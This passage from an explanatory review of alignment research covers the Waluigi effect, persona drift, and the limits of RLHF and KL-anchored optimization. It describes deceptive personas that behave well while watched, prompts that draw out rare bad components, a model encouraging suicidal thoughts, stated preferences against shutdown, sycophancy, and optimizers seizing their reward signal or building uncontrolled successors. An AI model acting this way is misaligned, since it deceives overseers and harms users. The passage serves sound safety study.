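Nardo gives the example of a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible and that a patriot eats a full English breakfast. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob is lying to the police in a dictatorship that controls what people eat for breakfast. Bob could also simply dislike croissants, as a character in a romantic comedy might. A model that predicts text as well as a reader does will give some weight to both possibilities, so the lines that present Bob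 as hating croissants also suggest a Waluigi who secretly loves them and is more of a rebel than a villain.

### Where would the opposite persona come from?

Nardo gives three reasons to expect this effect, which he describes as versions of the same explanation. One is that rules tend to appear where people break them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, its users have probably been discussing them. Suppose that one forum in a hundred has these discussions, and that such forums are 50 times as likely as others to post the rule. Seeing the rule then raises the probability that a forum has them from 1% to about 34%. Nardo notes that this also holds outside fiction, since a law against motorbike gangs suggests that a country has some.

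This reasoning works best for a rule stated in a prompt. Post-training mostly supplies examples of good conduct and rewards for it, which is different evidence. If a forum bans discussion of pink elephants and has a thousand pages of posts that obey the ban, its members probably don't break it often.

Another reason is that once a character has been specified, specifying its opposite takes little extra information. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for how strongly the character has it, such as +0.8 for politeness and −0.7 for racism. Most of the information goes into defining the traits, and reversing the signs adds very little. If it takes 100 bits to pick out a helpful assistant from all possible characters, it might take only three more to pick out its opposite. Training has already supplied the 100 bits, so a user who wants the opposite has to supply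 only the other three.

This is the best argument for Nardo's actual claim, because it explains why training would make a difference. But a short description doesn't guarantee a high weight, since every polite answer in training lowers the weight of an openly rude assistant. One commenter on the essay also doubts that fine-tuning teaches the model much about friendliness or unfriendliness. Pretraining is far longer and has already covered both, so fine-tuning may only steer the model between them.

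The remaining reason is that stories pair heroes with villains. The heroes of *101 Dalmatians* are kind people who love dogs and want a family, so a viewer can guess that a cruel, childless woman who hates dogs will soon arrive. But Cruella De Vil is a separate character, and the heroes stay kind after she appears. The example supports predicting a villain somewhere in the text. A model would have to draw on a narrower group of plots, in which a character who seemed good was evil all along, to predict that the assistant itself will turn bad.

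### Do conversations drift into the bad persona?

Nardo also made a stronger conjecture, that Waluigis are attractors, meaning that the model is more likely to fall into the bad persona the longer a conversation lasts, and stays there once it does. The argument is that a Waluigi can pretend to be a Luigi, but never the reverse. A single villainous line therefore rules out a Luigi, but any amount of good behaviour is consistent with either persona.

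Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* tested this with a toy example. Luigi always outputs A, and Waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability. The KL divergence of Luigi from Waluigi is log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the divergence of Waluigi from Luigi is infinite. This is the asymmetry Nardo had in mind, but each A is still 2:1 evidence for Luigi. If both personas start at 50%, their weights change as follows.

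| Number of outputs | Waluigi's weight if all were A | Chance that at least one was B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 49.95% |

The chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because half the time the speaker is Luigi from the start. In general, the chance can't exceed Waluigi's starting weight. If that weight is one in a thousand, at most one conversation in a thousand will ever produce a B, however long it lasts.

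Another commenter replied that this assumes perfect memory. Suppose the model's context holds only the last ten outputs and Waluigi keeps producing B once exposed. Ten As in a row are 1,024:1 evidence for Luigi, so Waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1025. Each further output then has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, which would drop Luigi's weight to zero for good, so the switch to Waluigi is certain to happen eventually.

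The average wait for a B after a run of As depends heavily on how many outputs are remembered. It is about 2,050 more outputs with a memory of ten, but about two million with a memory of twenty. The wait can be shorter if Waluigi is better disguised. If it produces a B only 1% of the time, ten As reduce its weight only from 50% to 47%, and the average wait is about 210 outputs. Limited memory can't explain a switch within the first few exchanges, though, because all the earlier outputs are still in memory.

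One commenter also questioned the original objection's assumption that the prior includes a character who stays good forever. If every character had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning bad at each exchange, half of them would have turned after about 693 exchanges, even with perfect memory. But stories also contain villains who reform and heroes who were only pretending to be bad, so the model could become good again. Nardo replied that such a double agent would still be deceptive and manipulative.

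Nardo accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that the transition isn't inevitable and that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. Nardo also suggested that "attractor" might be the wrong word for the essay's point, which was that Luigi's weight grows slowly and can fall again, while Waluigi's can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there.

The main evidence at the time was the behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in early 2023. In the conversations that Nardo cited, the chatbot became rude or rebellious and never became polite again. Commenters suspected that poor fine-tuning caused this, and that users had picked out the most striking cases. Examples of conversations that went wrong can't show how often this happens. A rude exchange also stays in the context window, which makes the model more likely to continue in the same tone, whether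 or not it has a hidden persona.

More recent experiments fit the attractor conjecture poorly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models talk to simulated users for up to 15 turns and tracked how far the models drifted along the Assistant Axis. They drifted furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and stayed near the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

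But the models weren't stuck in a permanent state. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell along the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on that message and much less on its previous position, although earlier turns also influence what the user says. If the models had been stuck, their previous position should have mattered more. The characters at the far end of the axis include bards, ghosts and hermits, so that end isn't an evil version of the Assistant. The roles of angel and demon are also about equally far from the Assistant, though models playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

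Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found something like attractors. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, then compared the replies using numerical representations of the text. Each model's debates tended to end in their own region of the representation space, even when the copies had no assigned sides. When different models debated, some pulled their partners towards their own style, Claude Haiku especially strongly. The experiment is evidence that conversations settle, but its measurements don't show whether they settle on a harmful persona.

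Ko and Geiping also describe an attractor that Anthropic reported in 2025. Over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse, symbolic spiritual language. One possible explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerated the other's positive tendencies, and the exaggerations compounded. If so, the conversations were drifting towards an extreme form of the trained persona rather than its opposite.

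### Does human feedback spare deceptive personas?

Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback can't remove a deceptive Waluigi and might make chatbots worse. A Waluigi that knows it is being watched gives the answers graders want, so training doesn't make it less likely.

One commenter imagined a model with equal weight on Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, an openly hostile villain from the same games. Training eliminates Bowser, so Luigi and Waluigi each rise from a third to a half. Waluigi becomes more common, but only as much as Luigi does, and the total weight of the bad personas falls from two thirds to a half. The same thing happened with the honest and deceptive business plans that scored alike. The bigger change is that Waluigi goes from half of the bad personas' weight to all of it, so misconduct becomes rarer but harder to detect.

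Waluigi can gain on Luigi only if something in training favours it, and another commenter asked what that could be. A persona that behaves perfectly for now and later starts ranting about toaster ovens would also get good grades, but nobody expects training to strengthen it. Nardo suggested that the surviving personas might see others being eliminated and learn to deceive. A reply pointed out that training gradually adjusts a single distribution rather than selecting from a population of separate personas.

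A commenter gave the most concrete answer, proposing that good and bad behaviour might share a circuit in the network. The circuit might produce good behaviour when some internal signal is positive and bad behaviour when it is negative. If the signal were always positive during training, rewards would strengthen the whole circuit, including the part that nobody has tested. An unusual input that made the signal negative could then produce worse behaviour than it would have before training.

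This would be a genuine Waluigi effect, but the evidence for it is thin. The commenter found neurons in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that normally took only small negative values but became positive in response to specially chosen prompts. Separately, a program that had learned to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its usual value. Another commenter noted that incompetence is not the opposite of competence. Neither result shows that training for a good trait strengthened its opposite.

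Nardo also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that language models expressed worrying attitudes, such as a preference not to be shut down. Most of these tendencies generally increased with model size and the amount of human-feedback training. The models are now old, and the results are weak evidence for a hidden Waluigi because a persona hiding its aims wouldn't state them when asked. A wish to keep running also isn't clearly the opposite of helpfulness, since a character devoted to helping people might express the same wish.

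### Can a rare persona stay out of reach?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach the question mathematically, using a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by its average score. They then split the model into a badly behaved component P₋ with weight w and a well-behaved component P₊:

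P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊.

Their main theorem assumes that the weight w is greater than zero and that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the two components stay distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from P₋, the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ over each new sentence is more than b nats on average, however much text came before.

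Given these assumptions, for any small positive ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length need be no more than about

(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / b sentences.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of the bad component start at about w, and each sentence typical of that component multiplies them by about e^b. After n sentences, the odds are about w·e^(nb), so the bad component dominates once nb exceeds log(1/w). The other two terms account for the remaining influence of the good component. A KL budget of log(1/w) is also enough to make a persona with weight w certain, so rarity is equally weak protection against prompts and optimizers.

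Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Meta's Llama models. They could not extract a real component, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly. They suggest that log(1/w) could be between 18 and 30, which puts w between about one in 70 million and one in ten trillion, and that b could be between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences.

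Best-of-n sampling helps only a little. Even if it selects on the true behaviour score, the system gives a bad answer whenever all n answers are bad. The chance that at least one answer comes from the good component is at most n times that component's remaining weight, so for the same guarantee that weight has to be n times smaller. This adds log n to the numerator of the formula. With n = 100, the guaranteed length grows by 0.9 sentences at b = 5 and by 0.2 sentences at b = 20.

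Well-behaved text has a larger effect. If developers place reassuring instructions before the conversation, the amount of text a user needs to elicit bad behaviour grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. The model's own good replies also count as evidence for the good component, so a user has to supply more text over a conversation than in a single prompt. This agrees with the commenters' objection to Nardo, because good behaviour makes later good behaviour more likely.

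The theorem shows what a carefully chosen prompt can do, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary conversations to turn bad. It also leaves out Nardo's main worry, a Waluigi that behaves well whenever someone is watching, because the theorem assumes a component that scores badly after every prompt. A persona that mostly imitates the good one would also have a small b, and the prompt the theorem guarantees gets longer as b shrinks.

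Other research supports the idea that models weigh evidence in roughly this way. If each example adds a similar amount to the log odds of a concept, the model's belief in it should follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports such a curve and uses a fitted Bayesian model to predict when behaviour will suddenly change. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a way to read a model's belief about its persona from its internal state instead of its answers, which might make it possible to detect a shift before it affects behaviour.

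Wolf and colleagues also offer a more precise version of Nardo's claim. Human-feedback training may make bad behaviour rarer, which lowers w, while making it easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which raises b. They estimated that b was about five times as high in a model trained with human feedback as in a pretrained model, for both behaviours they tested. Suppose training doubles log(1/w) from 9 to 18 and raises b from 2 to 10. The bad component becomes about 8,000 times rarer, but the ratio log(1/w)/b falls from 4.5 sentences to 1.8, so the opposite persona would be easier to bring out on purpose. Wolf and colleagues present the claim as an open conjecture, and it depends on how well a fine-tuned copy represents a real component.

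### Does limiting change force the opposite persona up?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a theorem that seems to confirm the Waluigi effect for anchored training. Instead of adding personas together, they multiply them:

P(y) ∝ P₁(y)^(a₁) · P₂(y)^(a₂) · …, where the exponents add up to one.

In the mixtures considered so far, each text comes from a single persona. Here every persona influences every text, and the exponents measure how strongly. A Waluigi with an exponent of 0.1 slightly raises the probability of everything it favours and slightly lowers the rest, rather than speaking 10% of the time.

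Now suppose developers raise Luigi's exponent by δ but allow the model's log-probabilities to change by only ε in total, measured as a root-mean-square average over its outputs. Let v be the size of Luigi's preferences on the same scale, and let c be how strongly Waluigi's preferences oppose them. If Waluigi is the only opposed persona, and nobody reduces the exponents of the others, then for small changes Waluigi's exponent must rise by at least about

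(δv² − εv) / c.

With v = 1, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.04 and c = 0.5, the increase is at least 0.12. Strengthening Luigi alone would move the outputs by 0.1, but the limit allows only 0.04, so something has to cancel the other 0.06, and each unit of Waluigi cancels half a unit of Luigi. Lee and colleagues show that a small KL budget is essentially equivalent to the limit ε, so the theorem looks like a warning about KL penalties.

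The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because Waluigi's added influence only offsets Luigi's, leaving the outputs almost unchanged. By the paper's formula for small changes, the probability of a bad event in this example could rise from 1% to at most about 1.4%. If developers allow the outputs to change by 0.1 or more, the theorem doesn't require Waluigi's influence to rise. The effect also disappears if other well-behaved personas lose influence instead. Later training could still cause a problem if it weakened Luigi and left a stronger Waluigi unopposed.

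Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small KL budget, developers can reduce bad outcomes more by first bringing out the Waluigi and then suppressing it than by only strengthening Luigi. One explanation is that once the bad persona is active, training can act directly against it as well as in favour of the good one. They caution that "persona" is only a convenient name for a component in their model, and that such components needn't correspond to anything recognizable inside a real network.

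*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a loosely similar practical method, in which eliciting a trait during training can suppress it afterwards. In one of its small experiments, a model trained only on Spanish answers in capital letters could learn to write Spanish without the capitals if the training elicited capitals, or capitals without the Spanish if it elicited Spanish. The suggested explanation is that models learn only what they don't already predict, so they learn little of a trait that the prompt already accounts for. That mechanism involves no opposed personas, so the method's success doesn't confirm the theorem.

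### What happens when developers reverse the training?

Nardo's definition suggests a direct test: train models towards a good trait by different amounts, then see how easily each one adopts the opposite. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran almost exactly this test in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They also ran a version with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the opposite training and ended up lower.

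Ji and colleagues explain this as a return to the prior, though it looks like the Waluigi effect. In their theory, a small amount of new training disturbs a model's fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the safety data, new training disturbs the fit to the safety data about a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

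The shape of the decline supports their explanation. Scores dropped quickly at first, then levelled off as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. If the good training had strengthened an opposite persona, the models might have gone well past that point. The rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, as expected if they were returning to their prior. That return is still a safety problem, because the prior includes harmful personas.

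Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the rebound also works in the other direction. They made base models misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad answers, then trained them on harmless ones. The misaligned behavior disappeared within a few training steps, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Nardo's asymmetry, in which good personas are fragile and bad ones permanent, didn't appear in this kind of training.

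Their theory treats the rebound as a force that depends on how one-sided the model has become. Let p be the probability of a good answer, and let G and H measure how repetitive the model's good and bad answers are, from near 0 for very varied answers to 1 for identical ones. In the simplest case, the force on p is

−pG + (1 − p)H.

If G and H are both 0.2, the force is −0.16 when p = 0.9 and +0.16 when p = 0.1, so it pulls the model back towards the middle. If the good answers are more repetitive, with G = 0.5, the force at p = 0.9 becomes −0.43. Safety training on narrow data should therefore be easier to undo. Huang and colleagues confirmed this using four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started out equally safe but lost their safety faster, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

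They also found that training a trait makes it easier to relearn, even after the training has been reversed. They trained models one way, reversed the training until the scores were back near their original level, and then repeated the first stage. The models learned faster the second time, especially if the first stage had been long. Good training therefore made good behaviour easier to restore, and models that had once been misaligned became misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning of models with at most about eight billion parameters, so they may not carry over to large-scale reinforcement learning.

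Training for a good trait can also strengthen a bad one that isn't its opposite. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, even when it was false, and that some cast doubt on the Apollo moon landings. A developer who tested these models only for coldness would have missed the problem, because flattery is much closer to warmth than coldness is.

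## Can the optimizer reach bad conduct that nobody in the training text showed?

Cohen and colleagues argue that an anchor would be unsafe to optimize against even if it were trained only on trustworthy people, with none of the harmful personas considered so far. They study an ideal predictor of people who never do anything terrible, and prove that an optimizer can still reach extreme behaviour with only a limited KL divergence from the predictor. This is possible because the training data leaves uncertain what those people would do in a situation it doesn't cover.

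### Close to the model, far from the person

Developers would like the optimized policy to stay close to a trusted person, but they only have a model that predicts that person. Training keeps the person's divergence from the model small, and a KL budget keeps the policy's divergence from the model small. These two limits don't guarantee that the policy is close to the person, because KL divergence doesn't work like distance on a map. An example with coins shows this.

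Suppose the trusted person always says tails, and the model gives heads a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model is nearly perfect by the standard used in training. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes says heads and the person never does. A better model, with a smaller but nonzero chance of heads, would have the same problem.

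This happens because training penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people go on to do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. These small probabilities hardly matter when someone samples from the model, but an optimizer can greatly increase them. In the coin example, a policy that always produces heads diverges from the prior by only 4.6 nats.

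### A rule that no data can exclude

Cohen and colleagues use an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction to find out how much leftover probability falls on dangerous behaviour. It assigns every computer program that could be generating the data a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Nobody could run it, but it serves as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

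In their setting, trusted humans choose the first actions in a single life that never restarts. The predictor learns from those actions, and an optimizer anchored to the predictor then takes over. At some point an event E happens for the first time. For example, E could be that the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House.

The proof pairs each program that predicts the humans with a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then takes actions that earn close to the maximum reward. If the variant is Δ bits longer, its starting weight is 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both programs make the same predictions until E, so earlier data can't favour either one, and the ratio is still 2^(−Δ) when E happens. Because every program in the mixture has such a variant, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight at that moment.

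From then on, all the variants act alike. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it, and switching to the reward maximizer costs at most Δ ln 2 nats. This is the usual price, ln(1/w), of adopting a persona with weight w, except that this persona need not appear anywhere in the training data. (The theorem as printed has Δ/ln 2, about twice as much, but the proof supports the smaller figure.)

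The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d,

where K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something.

- K(U) is the length of the utility function, the quantity that the optimizer maximizes. A program that adds up rewards is very short, however complicated the world that supplies them.
- K(E) is the length of a test for the event that triggers the switch.
- K(vξ) is the length of a number that tells the program when to stop searching for a better policy. It is the target value v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. Choosing v so that the product is a simple number keeps this term small, though the policy may then earn slightly less.
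- The constant d covers the remaining code, such as a search procedure and Bayes' rule.

This formula doesn't include the amount of safe data, the length of the agent's life, or how well the humans behaved. The optimizer can also imitate the predictor until E happens, using none of its budget, and then use all of it.

The quantity d may not be small compared with a typical KL budget, although Cohen and colleagues call it small. If everything in Δ fitted into 100 bytes of code, Δ would be 800 bits and the switch would require up to about 555 nats. A chatbot limited to 20 nats per conversation might not be able to make the switch. An agent that takes a million actions could make it with a budget of less than 0.0006 nats per action. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-lived agents than for short conversations.

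The theorem also does not directly address harm. Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent can get close to the maximum reward only by doing something unacceptable, such as seizing control of its own reward signal and stopping people from interfering. If honest work earned nearly as much reward, an optimizer with this budget would gain little by doing anything worse. The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists within the budget, so training would still have to find it.

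Without an optimizer, the same leftover probability is much less of a concern, because at Δ = 800 its guaranteed minimum is far too small for the behaviour to turn up by chance. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend pure imitation and rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. The two papers are compatible because this one concerns sampling from an imitator, while the other concerns searching its outputs for high rewards.

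### Why more data helps so slowly

The predictor's training text shows people meeting thousands of new situations without becoming reward maximizers. This is good evidence against the rule "maximize reward after the first surprise", but it is no evidence against "maximize reward after E", because E hasn't happened yet.

More data does help a little, because it uses up simple events and the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm.

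The proof uses the step count, because reaching step T is always a new event and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, after about a billion steps, the next power of two is roughly 2^30, which a program can specify by storing the number 30. After about a trillion steps, it would have to store 40. With a thousand times more data, describing the event takes less than one extra bit, which adds under 0.7 nats to the bound on the penalty for switching.

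A language model learns from many separate documents, so it has no single clock of this kind. Cohen and colleagues argue that similar problems still occur in practice, and point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

More data about human preferences doesn't solve this problem, because it improves the reward and leaves the anchor unchanged. The budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. But their theory assumes that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, so it leaves out rare disasters. A budget that makes good use of the preference data could still be large enough to allow the switch that Cohen and colleagues describe.

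### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and was also the anchor for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

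The usual penalty per token didn't work well in this setup. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was high enough to stop it from learning. The researchers instead designed the network to stay within a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

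With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silent turns are short, so many more of them fit into a conversation, and the teacher fit in even more by switching from double to single line spacing. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it used almost its whole budget to move toward the same behavior and partly succeeded.

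As with a switch of persona, most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total divergence budget the same, which halved the average budget per token. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. They conclude that developers should track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

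GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

So more optimization made the teacher both worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues also argue that it moved the teacher further from real people than from the model. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the anchor does in only one of every e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats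 from real people while staying within 10 nats of the model.

This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted such conversations, and the calculation is exact only if the agent falls silent almost every time. Web text might also contain blank worksheets, unfinished scripts and badly copied transcripts in which a speaker's name has nothing after it, and the model could have learned empty turns from those. The experiment therefore shows that a small budget can produce strange behaviour, but not that the behaviour was missing from the training text.

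Silence also involves no deceit or planning. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test one step of their argument, that a policy is simple because it maximizes reward. Silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns, and it happened to score well.

A real anchor would probably also penalize sophisticated schemes more than silence, because the penalty stays low after the switch only if the anchor can predict what the new policy will do next. Any base model can predict another blank line, but predicting a sophisticated plan takes some ability to plan. With a weak anchor, a policy following such a plan would keep incurring penalties for moves the anchor failed to predict. A stronger base model would predict more of them, so the ideal result may become more relevant as models improve.

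A contributor to the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mostly keeps a model's sentences natural and does little to constrain its long-term plans. If so, a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. The silent teacher is a cruder case, since even its individual turns were odd.

### Earlier measurements of over-optimization

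Cohen and colleagues offer their result as one explanation of a pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, in which true quality rises and then falls as a model moves away from its starting point. The pattern is regular enough that the curve Gao and colleagues chose for best-of-n using up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats) correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

One of their findings doesn't obviously fit the worry about stronger anchors. When they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, true quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. But both models are small by current standards and answered ordinary prompts, so the comparison is a weak test of behavior in unprecedented situations.

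Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. How often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Models with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length, and correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't eliminate over-optimization. This agrees with the silent teacher, in that optimization with a small KL budget tends to produce simple changes.

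### An imitator that asks for help

Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance could make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on it lets an optimizer carry out the highest-scoring plan 1% of the time, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of a person who would never do it. A KL limit measured from that perfect copy would rule the plan out. The weakness they found therefore comes from the imperfect anchor, which they propose to replace.

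Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed a suitable one, a pessimistic imitator. Like an ordinary Bayesian predictor, it keeps a weighted list of models of the person it imitates. It ranks them by weight and drops any model whose weight is less than a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

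They illustrate it with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. At one point, the most likely model of the agent gave a particular recommendation a probability of 22%, while the other models still under consideration gave it between 11% and 44%. The imitator therefore used 11%, the lowest of these. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or 1.5% of the time, and no client quit.

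As long as the true model of the person stays on the list, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy within a finite number of nats of the imitator can do it. In the coin example, the true model gives heads zero probability, so the minimum is also zero.

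In an ordinary mixture, each variant that turns into a reward maximizer would add some probability to the behaviour it predicts. Here, adding a program to the list can only lower an action's probability, so at worst these variants make the imitator ask for help more often. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the same construction as a defence against mesa-optimizers, which are parts of a learned system that pursue goals of their own, but doesn't claim that eliminating them will be easy in practice.

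The guarantee requires the list to include the true model of the person from the start, but no real model of a human is exactly right. The designers also have to set α well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. If α is a thousandth of that weight, the true model stays on the list with a probability of at least 99.9%.

A smaller α makes the guarantee more reliable but allows more requests for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the chance of asking shrinks over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite. But for the restaurant example, the proven limit on that sum is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight, so the figure of 487 requests comes from the simulation, not from the theorem.

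Nobody knows how to build a good approximation for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the list, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all overlook the same possibility. They report no experiments with the pessimistic anchor. They accept that the anchor would limit what a superhuman system could do, and describe the goal as decently superhuman performance without catastrophe.

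### Using the same uncertainty as a brake

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a successor to this work, drops the anchor. Its agent maximizes reward and predicts its environment using a form of Solomonoff induction. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a terrible reward of −L is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little left to gain and a lot to lose, so it avoids anything unfamiliar.

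This reverses the argument about reward maximizers. For any simple event that hasn't happened yet, there is a short program in which every reward after that event is −L, and past experience can't rule it out. If the agent gives this program a probability p, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. When the expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is two million, a probability of one in a million is enough to trigger this.

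Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent's optimizing part is never the first to cause E. If the mentors never cause E, then E never happens. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. This is partly because it hands control to mentors at random times to learn from them.

The protection requires a much larger L for complicated events, because each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L needed. The proven upper bound on how many times the agent hands over control grows in proportion to L. For L of a million, a planning horizon of about 100 steps and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about seven billion handovers. The actual number could be much lower, but nobody has tested this, because the agent is not computable.

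The handcuffs also block novel actions whether they are good or bad. If curing a disease would require something no mentor has ever done, they block that too. Ebtekar and Cohen mention another gap. The agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### When the task is beyond any human

Both remedies define safe behaviour by what trusted people or mentors would do. Replying to Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. The commenter thinks that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does. A person can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria and reward it, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it.

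Another commenter replied that anyone who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, but added that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. The theorem complicates this reply because even Solomonoff induction, which extrapolates as carefully as any method could, leaves enough doubt about human behaviour for an optimizer to exploit. Extrapolating rewards is a problem too, since Cohen and colleagues assume throughout that the reward fails at its extremes.

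A third comment compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases, an optimizer finds a small change with a large effect. Checking an image at several scales can help against adversarial examples, so the commenter wonders whether developers could check a summary of the model's output as well. Each blank line may be likely given the last one, but a summary that reads "the teacher ignored the student for the whole lesson" might be very unlikely. The commenter adds that someone would need to test whether the probabilities of such summaries separate bad policies from good ones.

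## What do fine-tuning experiments show about persona shifts?

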